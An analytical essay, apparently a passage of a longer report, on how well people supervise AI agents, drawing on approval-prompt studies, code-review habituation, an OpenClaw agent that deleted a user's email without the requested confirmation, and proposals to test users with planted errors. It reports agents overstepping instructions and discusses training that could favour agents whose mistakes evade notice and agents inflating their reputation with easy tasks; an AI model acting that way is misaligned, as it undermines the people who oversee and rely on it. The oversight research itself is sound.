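A person can notice a mistake, or a reason for doubt, and still accept the work. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people had the browsing agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

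In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured whether people noticed an AI system's mistakes separately from whether they acted on them. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

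The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores but only 10% of the sound ones, so they often noticed that something was wrong. Yet noticing an error made little difference to whether they revised their own ratings. They revised 21% of them where the AI's score was altered and 17% where it was sound.

However, the experts may have been right to do nothing in this case. They had already scored the videos, so an expert who noticed a bad AI score could reasonably keep their own. An agent's supervisor has to act, because the agent's mistake remains unless somebody corrects it. The result mainly shows that the number of corrections people make is a poor measure of what they noticed.

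In the first round of scoring, before the experts saw any AI output, all 12 accepted a video's explanation of cell division as essentially correct, although it placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. One of them commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it, so this expert assessed their own competence accurately but still passed the error.

Some people knowingly skip checks. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that accepting unchecked output was "more of a discipline problem", not a matter of awareness. Another said that, when really busy, they might not realise they were doing it. More accurate self-assessment could help the second user, but the first already knows they skip checks and would need a reason, or a requirement, to do them.

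## Does experience make people better supervisors?

The people in these experiments supervised an agent for about an hour. Someone who has run one for months has had time to learn where it goes wrong, but also to get used to clicking "allow". Records from real use cover hundreds of thousands of people. Most of these records come from programming, and the largest sets come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and so has an interest in the results.

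"Experience" could mean time spent using an agent or familiarity with the subject of the work. There is better evidence that subject knowledge improves supervision than that time with an agent does.

### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops).

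Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a sharper sense of when they are needed. Users' reasons for interrupting give this view some support. They were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%.

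The same numbers also fit a less encouraging explanation. Users may have tired of approval prompts, switched them off, and now stop the agent only when a problem is too obvious to miss. The increase in interruptions isn't evidence against this, because switching off prompts creates more occasions to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt a quarter of the turns that run under auto-approval and none of the turns in which they approve each action. If auto-approved turns go from 20% to 40% of the total, interruptions double from 5% to 10%, even though nobody has become more watchful. This example is simplified, since people do interrupt when approving by hand, but it comes close to the real figures.

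To choose between the readings, we'd need to know how many mistakes the agent made and how many of them users caught. Nine interruptions in 100 turns would be excellent supervision if the agent made ten mistakes worth stopping, but poor supervision if it made forty. Anthropic counted interruptions, but not the mistakes users didn't interrupt. It also mentions two other possible causes: experienced users may take on harder tasks, and new users started with approval prompts because that was the default.

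The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Users that keen probably trusted the agent more than most did on their first day. Users who had a disaster in their first month may have stopped using it.

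Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this as good news too, and it may be. But if more interventions can mean better monitoring and fewer can mean a better agent, the number of interventions is not much use for judging the supervisor.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding sessions, gives another reason for doubt. Users objected to the agent's response after roughly 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when they left all the coding to the agent as when they shared it. But the code left entirely to the agent introduced security weaknesses at about 3.2 times the rate of the shared code, so users who objected about equally often let through very different numbers of flaws.

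### Approving more and commenting less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared individual reviewers with their earlier selves, which partly addresses the bias that arises when some reviewers quit and others stay. It covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by AI agents.

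These reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while the rate at which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They also left fewer comments on particular lines, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. Overall, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

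Yu, Jia and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation, in which people who have seen a lot of harmless code stop looking hard at the next piece. They argue that if reviewers had merely learned to trust good agents, approvals would have risen but inspection would have stayed as thorough. This doesn't quite follow, because reviewers comment mostly when they find something to criticise, so better code would bring both more approvals and fewer comments. The agents' makers updated them during 2025, and the study did not measure whether the code improved.

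Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The number of agent reviews a person had done also predicted approval better than the calendar date did. This counts against the idea that the agents' code got better, because an update reaches every reviewer at about the same time. It doesn't refute the idea, because each person's experience increases as time passes, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

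Some people notice that they have become less careful supervisors over time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less after it had worked reliably several times. One interviewee kept seeing similar requests and said, "after that, I stopped caring".

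Still, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, and nobody compared these answers with what people did. Of the 115 respondents, 73% believed they fully understood the agent's behaviour, but 62.6% said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. In the interviews, Salerno and colleagues found that people were often confident only about what they could see, such as the agent's output, and were much less sure what went on behind it.

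Checking an agent's work less is sometimes right. If the agent goes from one mistake in ten jobs to one in a hundred, a user who still reads every line is probably wasting time. But users judge whether an agent has improved largely by the mistakes they notice, and they notice fewer when they check less, so an agent can seem to improve just because its user is checking less.

### Knowing the subject of the work

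Subject knowledge has a clearer link with good results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people. For each session, an AI model rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or the other way round.

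A model also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A "verified" success needed concrete evidence as well, such as a passing test, a matching change saved to the project, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript contained clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts. The results in the table are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software job.

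| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems nearly as useful as mastery. Occupation matters less, with people in software jobs reaching verified success in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of software workers'.

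In an example from Anthropic that closely resembles our accountant, someone who has never used Python counts as an expert at a task because they state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it mishandles at month-end. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, another programming language, counts as a beginner at Rust. This is consistent with the silent-defect experiment, where success correlated with self-rated Python skill but not with experience using agents.

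The study has a serious weakness as evidence about supervision, though, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. Asking the agent to run tests can raise both ratings, since it makes the user look more expert and the passing tests count as verification. Verified work can also be wrong, because work with a silent defect may still pass its tests and the user may thank the agent for it. And because the users didn't rate themselves, the study can't show whether the novices knew they were novices.

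### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The most direct test of manual approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

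Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At least within a session, more practice at answering prompts went with worse answers. Some of the drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so make up more of those still answering late in a session.

Anthropic tested auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. We can use the published counts to work out how the two overlapped.

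| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If Anthropic had required approval from both the tester and the automated check, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The 5% figure is based on six refusals, so it could easily be off by a few points. Even so, a person who approves prompts as these testers did would catch few of the dangerous commands that the check misses.

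Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. New Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode from 14 August 2026, and in October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps. The testers also weren't working in their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose and less reason to read each command. Some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. People guarding their own work might well do better than 13.6%. Nobody asked the testers to rate themselves, and some may have known they were approving commands without checking them, so the experiment is evidence of poor supervision but not of overconfidence.

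Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

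How well people supervise an agent seems to depend on what they are asked to approve as well as on who they are. Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Part of the difference arises because most single commands are harmless, and because people can reject a safe plan when they'd prefer a different design. But users can also judge a plan against what they want done, which they know, and they see plans much less often than permission prompts. The accountant could say at once that the agent must leave last year's entries alone, though she might not recognise the command that would alter them. People who often reject plans may still miss flawed ones, as most participants did in the experiment with payments and bookings.

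Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had created a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many had allowed anything that runs through a programming language such as Python. In practice, this seemingly limited permission allows almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. We don't know how many of these users realised this.

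### Weeks of success on a test inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described what happened when she used OpenClaw on her email. She works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, so she knew more about the risks than nearly any other user. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had first tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting.

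Yue's agent started deleting her mail without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She called this a "rookie mistake" and, in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, wrote that she "got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox".

The real inbox was much bigger, and Fortune (2026) reports that it was too large for the safeguard she had used in the trial. An AI model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software condenses the earlier part (a step called compaction). An instruction given at the start can drop out, as Yue's did. Her test inbox was too small to cause this problem, so she would have learned nothing about the danger from another month of success on it.

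We can't judge from one story how often this happens, since people whose agents move from a test inbox to a real one without trouble have little reason to post about it. But her mistake is easy to make, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose the accountant wonders whether she catches 90% of an agent's mistakes or only 30%, and thinks the two equally likely. She supervises 50 jobs and hears of no mistake that got past her. If the agent gets a share e of jobs wrong and she catches a share c of those, the chance of such a clean record is

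(1 − e × (1 − c))⁵⁰

provided that every missed mistake eventually comes to light. The last column of the table gives the probability she should then assign to being the better supervisor.

| The 50 jobs | Chance of a clean record if she catches 90% | Chance if she catches 30% | Probability that she catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (agent wrong in 1%) | 95% | 70% | 57% |
| Harder (agent wrong in 10%) | 61% | 3% | 96% |
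| Either kind, but missed mistakes never come to light | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A clean record on easy jobs should barely move her estimate of her own competence from 50%, because a careless supervisor would usually have one too. The same record on harder jobs is strong evidence that she supervises well. If the mistakes she misses stay hidden, she learns nothing from either record, although 50 jobs without a complaint would probably feel like success.

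In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what people learn about an AI adviser when they do and don't see the correct answers. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with the adviser, and could then change their answers. The adviser had always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they didn't see it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a bad track record did not make the adviser less persuasive.

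Even immediate feedback worked imperfectly. In one of the experiments, 61% of people adopted an adviser's fifth answer after seeing it proved wrong four times in a row, though they had been especially unsure about that question. The adviser, unlike most agents, was also trying to mislead them. Jones and colleagues found that trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. A user who starts with that much trust in an agent and never sees its silent defects has no reason to trust it less.

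Yue could have learned more from a day with a full-sized copy of her inbox than from weeks with a small one. A trial is most informative when it includes whatever will make the real job difficult, such as its size or odd cases. But the user has to know what those difficulties are, and even Yue, an alignment director, hadn't thought of the inbox's size.

### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

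Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi take the most pessimistic view of experience. Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine can do, the less its operator practises the work or follows what is going on, and the less ready the operator is to take over when the machine fails.

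In Claude Code's auto mode, if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. So users see fewer routine prompts, but they must still decide which changes are high-stakes and approve actions by hand when something has gone wrong.

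Mitchell and colleagues make two claims that need different evidence. One is that supervisors stop paying attention. The approval study and older research on automation both support this. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". This is a problem for people who run agents, because much of the appeal is being able to do something else while the agent works.

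The other claim is that supervisors lose their skills over months or years, but the evidence about agents is thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports from developers who feel distant from their own code, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs from checking an agent's work, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. In the experiment with 36 programmers, experienced agent users were no worse at catching silent defects. That is some evidence against rapid skill loss, though such a small experiment could have missed a modest effect. Whether supervisors lose attention or skill matters in practice because a break may restore attention, while a lost skill takes retraining.

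Mitchell and colleagues argue against the idea that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, they say, whereas an agent acts, and agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The point about speed is persuasive, because a user who has learned that an agent muddles dates may go on checking dates after an update has fixed them, and overlook whatever it now gets wrong. Clearer records and explanations may not solve the problem either, because people don't always read them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

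The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to their output. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as signs of good work, training could favour agents whose mistakes are easy to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened. It is plausible, though, because when people approve 97% of the time, an approval is weak evidence of the quality of any one action.

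Most of the proposed remedies are for organisations. A firm can enforce breaks, rotate its reviewers, and make sure that whoever checks the work doesn't gain from approving it. These measures still work when supervisors misjudge their own alertness. But someone who runs an agent at home has no colleague to rotate with and gains from every approval.

They can, however, follow another of the paper's suggestions and occasionally do the underlying task without AI. The accountant could reconcile one month in four by hand before she looks at the agent's version. This would take some of the time the agent saves her, but it would keep her in practice. It would also give her an independent answer to compare with the agent's, which could reveal the kinds of mistake she has been missing.

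## Could an agent tool test its user and set permissions by the result?

An agent's software already receives its user's approvals, edits and rejections, so it could try to estimate from them how well the user supervises. This tool-side competence check could also be used to set capability-gated permissions, which the agent would get only after the user had shown the ability to supervise what they allow.

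A gate of this kind needs a way to measure the user's competence, a threshold, and a set of actions the agent may take once the user reaches it. At first, the accountant's agent might only draft ledger entries for her to post. Once she had caught enough mistakes in its drafts, it could post routine entries itself. It still couldn't log in to the server, because catching ledger mistakes wouldn't show that she could supervise work there. Its permission to post might also lapse after a major update, since she would only have shown that she could catch the old version's mistakes.

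We know of no agent product or published experiment that has tested users and set permissions by the result, so the useful evidence comes from airports and cars. Michael and Roesner classified 21 proposed permission systems by how users state their rules and how the software derives and enforces them, and none of their categories involves testing the user's skill. The system in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicts which data a user would let an agent see, and asks the user when the prediction is uncertain. If a user approved everything, it would presumably predict more approvals, however badly they supervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certificates, but these would rate the agent instead of its user.

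### Ways to measure a user

A quiz before access would be the easiest test to give. The agent could ask the accountant whether a read-only login can delete records, which would be more demanding than OpenClaw's request for a "yes". But the quiz would measure what she knows, and people who know a subject still miss mistakes in it. Anyone installing an agent also has an AI that can answer the quiz for them.

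A questionnaire about the user's habits would probably be worse than a test. *XRIndex* developed one to identify people who are good at finding threats in X-ray images of bags, but it explained at most 7% of the differences in performance between people.

Airports can learn more about applicants by testing them on a sample of the job. *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) describes a test for applicants with 256 X-ray images, half of which contain a gun or a knife. According to CASRA (2012), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, people who scored higher on the test later detected more planted threats at work. An agent tool could similarly show a new user 20 finished tasks, some of them faulty, and ask which ones to reject.

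The tool could also ask the user to explain the agent's plan before approving it. This would test whether they understood the plan, and it might expose the kind of false confidence that Rozenblit and Keil found when they asked people to explain how zippers work. But people can understand a plan and still miss a flaw in it, or fail to notice when the agent departs from it. They can also paste in the agent's summary as their answer. It would be harder to fake an answer about something the plan doesn't mention, such as what will happen to a refund dated last year, though a second AI could probably answer that too.

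An agent tool could infer expertise from the transcript, which would take none of the user's time. An AI model did this in the study of 400,000 coding sessions, and the users it rated higher succeeded more often. However, a transcript mostly shows how people write, and may not show whether they check the agent's work. The tool could therefore rate someone who gives precise instructions but never opens the result above someone who writes in fragments but checks every file outside the tool. If permissions depended on the rating, users could also try to raise it by having another AI word their messages.

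A record of past supervision would count the user's corrections and the mistakes discovered later. It would leave out mistakes nobody found, and it would mean little if the work was easy, as the accountant's 50 clean jobs showed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that an AI agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A user who wanted more permissions could also build a good record by supervising only easy tasks, such as fifty packing lists.

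Planting errors in an agent's work comes closest to measuring a user's competence to supervise, because the location of each error is recorded and the software can check whether the user catches it. This seems feasible, since *Aegis* (2025) describes software that inserts labelled errors into the work of groups of AI agents, although it does so to test AI systems, not people.

The software would have to keep planted errors out of real work. A gun planted in an airport screening test exists only on the screen, but a false payment planted in a ledger makes the ledger wrong. The software would have to plant the error in a copy and remove it before anyone used the work, whether or not the user had noticed it.

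The score would also have to count false alarms, or a user could pass by rejecting everything. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that airport screeners raised an alarm in 0% to 19% of cases with no planted threat, depending on the screener.

Users could ask a second AI to find the errors planted in the test. Doing this only for the test would be cheating, but if they ran the same check on all their work, the score would correctly measure how well they and the second AI supervise together.

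### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a permission opens for people who catch at least 75% of an agent's mistakes. The accountant catches eight of ten planted errors, or 80%. To see how far luck could have affected this, we can calculate a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true catch rates that fit her result. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

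where p is the share she caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96. For eight of ten, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. For 16 of 20, it runs from 58% to 92%. Both intervals include 75%, so neither result shows that she is above the threshold.

If she kept catching 80% of planted errors, the lower end of the interval would reach 75% only after about 290 of them. At five jobs a day, with a planted error in one job in 20, reaching 290 would take more than four years, and even reaching ten would take 40 working days.

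The developers might accept more uncertainty and simply set a pass mark of 80%. The table shows who would get through.

| Share of mistakes the user really catches | Chance of catching at least 8 of 10 | Chance of catching at least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 85% | 82% | 83% |
| 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

A short test can separate very good supervisors from poor ones, but it often misjudges those near the threshold. Retakes also make it easier to pass by luck. Someone who catches 60% of errors has a 17% chance of passing the ten-error test on one attempt, but a 42% chance of passing at least once in three.

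A stricter rule could require users to catch all 12 errors. The lower end of the confidence interval for a passing user's catch rate would then be 76%. Only 3% of users who really catch 75% of errors would pass, but the rule would also fail 46% of those who catch 95%.

In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, each tester saw only one such command. That was enough to measure the group, but it is very little evidence about any one tester.

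All these figures depend on the assumption that the planted errors resemble the agent's real mistakes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most programmers fixed the silent defect in the billing task, but nearly all missed the one in the class-times task. Many people would therefore pass a test made up of errors like the billing defect but miss the class-times defect, even though both tasks were in Python.

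The difference between ledgers and servers is larger still. Suppose the accountant catches 90% of mistakes in ledger work and 10% in server work, and nine in ten of her jobs are ledger work and the rest are server work. If the software plants errors in proportion to her jobs, her overall catch rate will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. She would clear a 75% threshold and get access to a server where she misses nine mistakes in ten. So each domain needs its own score, which requires many more planted errors.

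### Planted threats at airports

Airports have tested security screeners with planted threats for decades. Threat image projection software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to between 1% and 4% of the bags on a screener's X-ray display, then tells the screener whether they caught each one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. These airports already set permissions by test results, but they do so for certified professionals who do one narrow task all day.

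In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues used nearly 1.2 million planted threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find how many it takes to measure a screener reliably. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Testing experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 planted threats per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 481. A typical screener saw 345 in half a year, far more than most people who run an agent at home could expect to see.

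With enough data, the scores predicted performance on real objects, which the airport tested by sending people through security with actual prohibited items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had about one and a half times the odds of finding a real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones, so a score of 90% on planted threats doesn't mean that a screener catches 90% of real ones. The odds of finding a knife were about half the odds of finding a gun.

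Planted threats work badly as a test when they are too easy. As screeners' average score approached 90%, their results bunched together and became less reliable. In the last half-year of the study, each screener would have needed to see 728 planted threats for a reliability of 0.9, and none had seen that many. Hofer and Schwaninger had also found that nearly all scores for 333 cabin-baggage screeners were high, and that seven months of these scores were too unreliable for judging individuals. With harder images of hold baggage, one month of scores was enough to reach a reliability of 0.70.

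Screeners can also learn to recognise the test. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners rated 34% of planted images as showing a visual fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag. If an AI writes the errors planted in an agent's work, those errors may also have a recognisable style, and a user could learn to spot that style while still missing the agent's real mistakes.

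Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who raises an alarm and hears that there was no planted threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Likewise, a user who queries a strange payment and learns that it wasn't a test might let a real mistake through.

Planted threats may be useful even if no permission depends on them. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, and real bombs are very rare, so airports also use planted threats to keep screeners alert and give them feedback. An agent tool could plant threats for the same reasons and show the score only to the user.

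### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla has required users to qualify for a consumer product that needs supervision. Its Full Self-Driving Beta could steer and brake, but the driver had to be ready to take over at any moment. In 2021, owners who had paid for it also needed a high Safety Score, which the car calculated from their driving. One version went only to drivers with a score of 100, and the next also went to those with 99, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD V10.3 Is Out For Drivers With Safety Score Of 99*. MobileSyrup reports that by September 2022, Tesla had lowered the threshold to 80 and over 160,000 owners had the software. That November, the company dropped the requirement for buyers in North America.

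In the versions of the score Tesla has published, nearly every factor measures driving by hand, such as hard braking and following too closely. These factors may not show how well a person supervises the automation, since someone who brakes smoothly may still not notice when the car is about to turn into the wrong lane. One factor does concern supervision: whether the car switched its automation off because the driver had ignored repeated warnings. This lowers an otherwise perfect day's score from 100 to about 97 under the current formula in Tesla's *Safety Score*, and to about 93 under the earlier formula in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*.

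Some people tried to pass but could not. InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces* reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, owned a Tesla with the paid option and did its best to earn a good score, but still didn't get access.

No public data show whether the score requirement prevented crashes. Tesla's figures made the beta look about five times as safe as ordinary driving, according to InsideEVs' *Check Out Tesla's FSD Beta Crash Stats*, but a score that admits careful drivers will produce a low crash rate even if it can't identify good supervisors. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) also calls Tesla's safety statistics misleading and incomplete in a letter to the regulator. A fairer test would compare drivers just above the threshold with those just below it who got access when Tesla lowered it.

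### Checking attention

Many cars also check whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla's older driver-assistance system, Autopilot, inferred this from small movements of the steering wheel. NHTSA concluded that this "weak driver engagement system" didn't suit a product that allowed drivers to do so much. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that in 211 of the crashes NHTSA analysed, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

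Some drivers cheated openly. In older Teslas, they could jam an orange into the steering wheel to imitate the pressure of a hand, as InsideEVs describes. More often, people learned what the check required. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 new Autopilot users for a month, during which they began responding to reminders faster and then looking away again. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the study with MIT, reports that the rate of first reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%.

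If an agent tool made people scroll to the end of a file before approving it, many would probably scroll without reading. The requirement would also bother people who were paying attention, just as about half of Autopilot's warnings went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel.

Of the 16 times the system locked a driver out for the rest of a trip, 12 involved the same person. An agent tool may therefore be able to identify an extreme case, such as a user who approves everything within a second, even if it can't certify that anyone else is competent.

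Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's controls, and NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a member of Congress was still asking NHTSA to act on misuse of Tesla's systems.

### Limiting the action, whoever the user is

Developers could limit what the agent can do instead of testing the user. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. Drafting an email is reversible, for example, but sending one or deleting a database is not. In high-stakes areas, the agent would get access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. They also want "safety floors", checks that nobody can skip for certain tasks, such as financial transactions.

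Requiring users to pass a test reduces the chance that a mistake gets through, while limiting the agent's actions reduces the loss when one does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent gets 10% of payments wrong, users catch 40% of those errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $60 per payment. A test that admitted only users who catch 60% of errors would reduce this to $40. A payment cap that kept the cost of each uncaught error to $100 would reduce it to $6 without testing anyone. It is usually easier to cut losses to a tenth with a cap than to find users who miss a tenth as many mistakes.

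The cap's drawback is that the user must make larger payments by hand. Undoing mistakes works only if somebody notices them. The accountant can restore a deleted folder from a backup, but a backup won't help with two swapped invoices that she never discovers.

Limits on actions can also reintroduce the problem of user competence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users write rules in advance that allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask. If a rule requires the agent to ask, the user gets an approval prompt for every such action, and the evidence on how people answer these prompts is poor. Caps, drafts and working copies still protect people who would have clicked "allow".

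Users may struggle to find out which limits an agent has. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed which tools an agent could use, six clearly showed the points at which someone could stop it, and two clearly showed how to recover from a bad action. Developers may have controls they don't describe, so this is evidence only about what they disclose.

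Limiting actions seems the better starting point because it doesn't require measuring the user. Its main drawback is that it restricts skilled people as much as unskilled ones. A systems administrator who can supervise an agent on a live server would face the same limits as the accountant. Testing could be useful here if everyone starts with the same safe defaults and people can have a particular limit removed by passing a test in that kind of work. Fewer people would need testing, and it would matter less if the test was somewhat inaccurate, although the moral objection to locking adults out for their own good would remain.

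### Privacy, rival tools and the company that sets the test

A record of every mistake a person missed would be sensitive. It could reveal that they are tired in the afternoons or getting worse with age, which an employer or insurer might want to know. Tesla used its score both to control access and to set insurance rates. Drivers had to opt in to the monitoring, but InsideEVs' *Tesla Turns Safety Into A Game* points out that people who had already paid for the beta had no other way to get it. An agent tool could reduce the risk by keeping the score on the user's device and deleting the details.

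Users who fail the test may remove it or switch to another tool. OpenClaw is open-source, so a user with some technical skill could delete the test from their own copy, and others could download a copy without it. Suppose an unskilled user loses $100 a year through an agent's mistakes without a test, $25 if the test restricts the agent, and $300 if they switch to a tool with few protections. The test then reduces total losses only if fewer than about 27% of restricted users switch. More of them would probably stay if the restricted agent still did most of what they wanted.

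The provider also has a financial reason to make the test too easy, because a company that charges for use loses money whenever the test keeps a customer out. When Tesla removed its threshold, it had $2.8 billion in deferred revenue, including payments for unfinished self-driving features. But Carrier Management (2022) said it was unclear whether wider access would let Tesla count more of that money as earned, so the deferred revenue doesn't show why Tesla removed the threshold.

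Tesla's current formula shows how a provider can design a score that rewards people for using its product. The formula scores miles driven with the automation on as 100, however well the driver supervised. Someone who scores 70 when driving by hand and uses the automation for 80% of their miles gets a combined score of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94.

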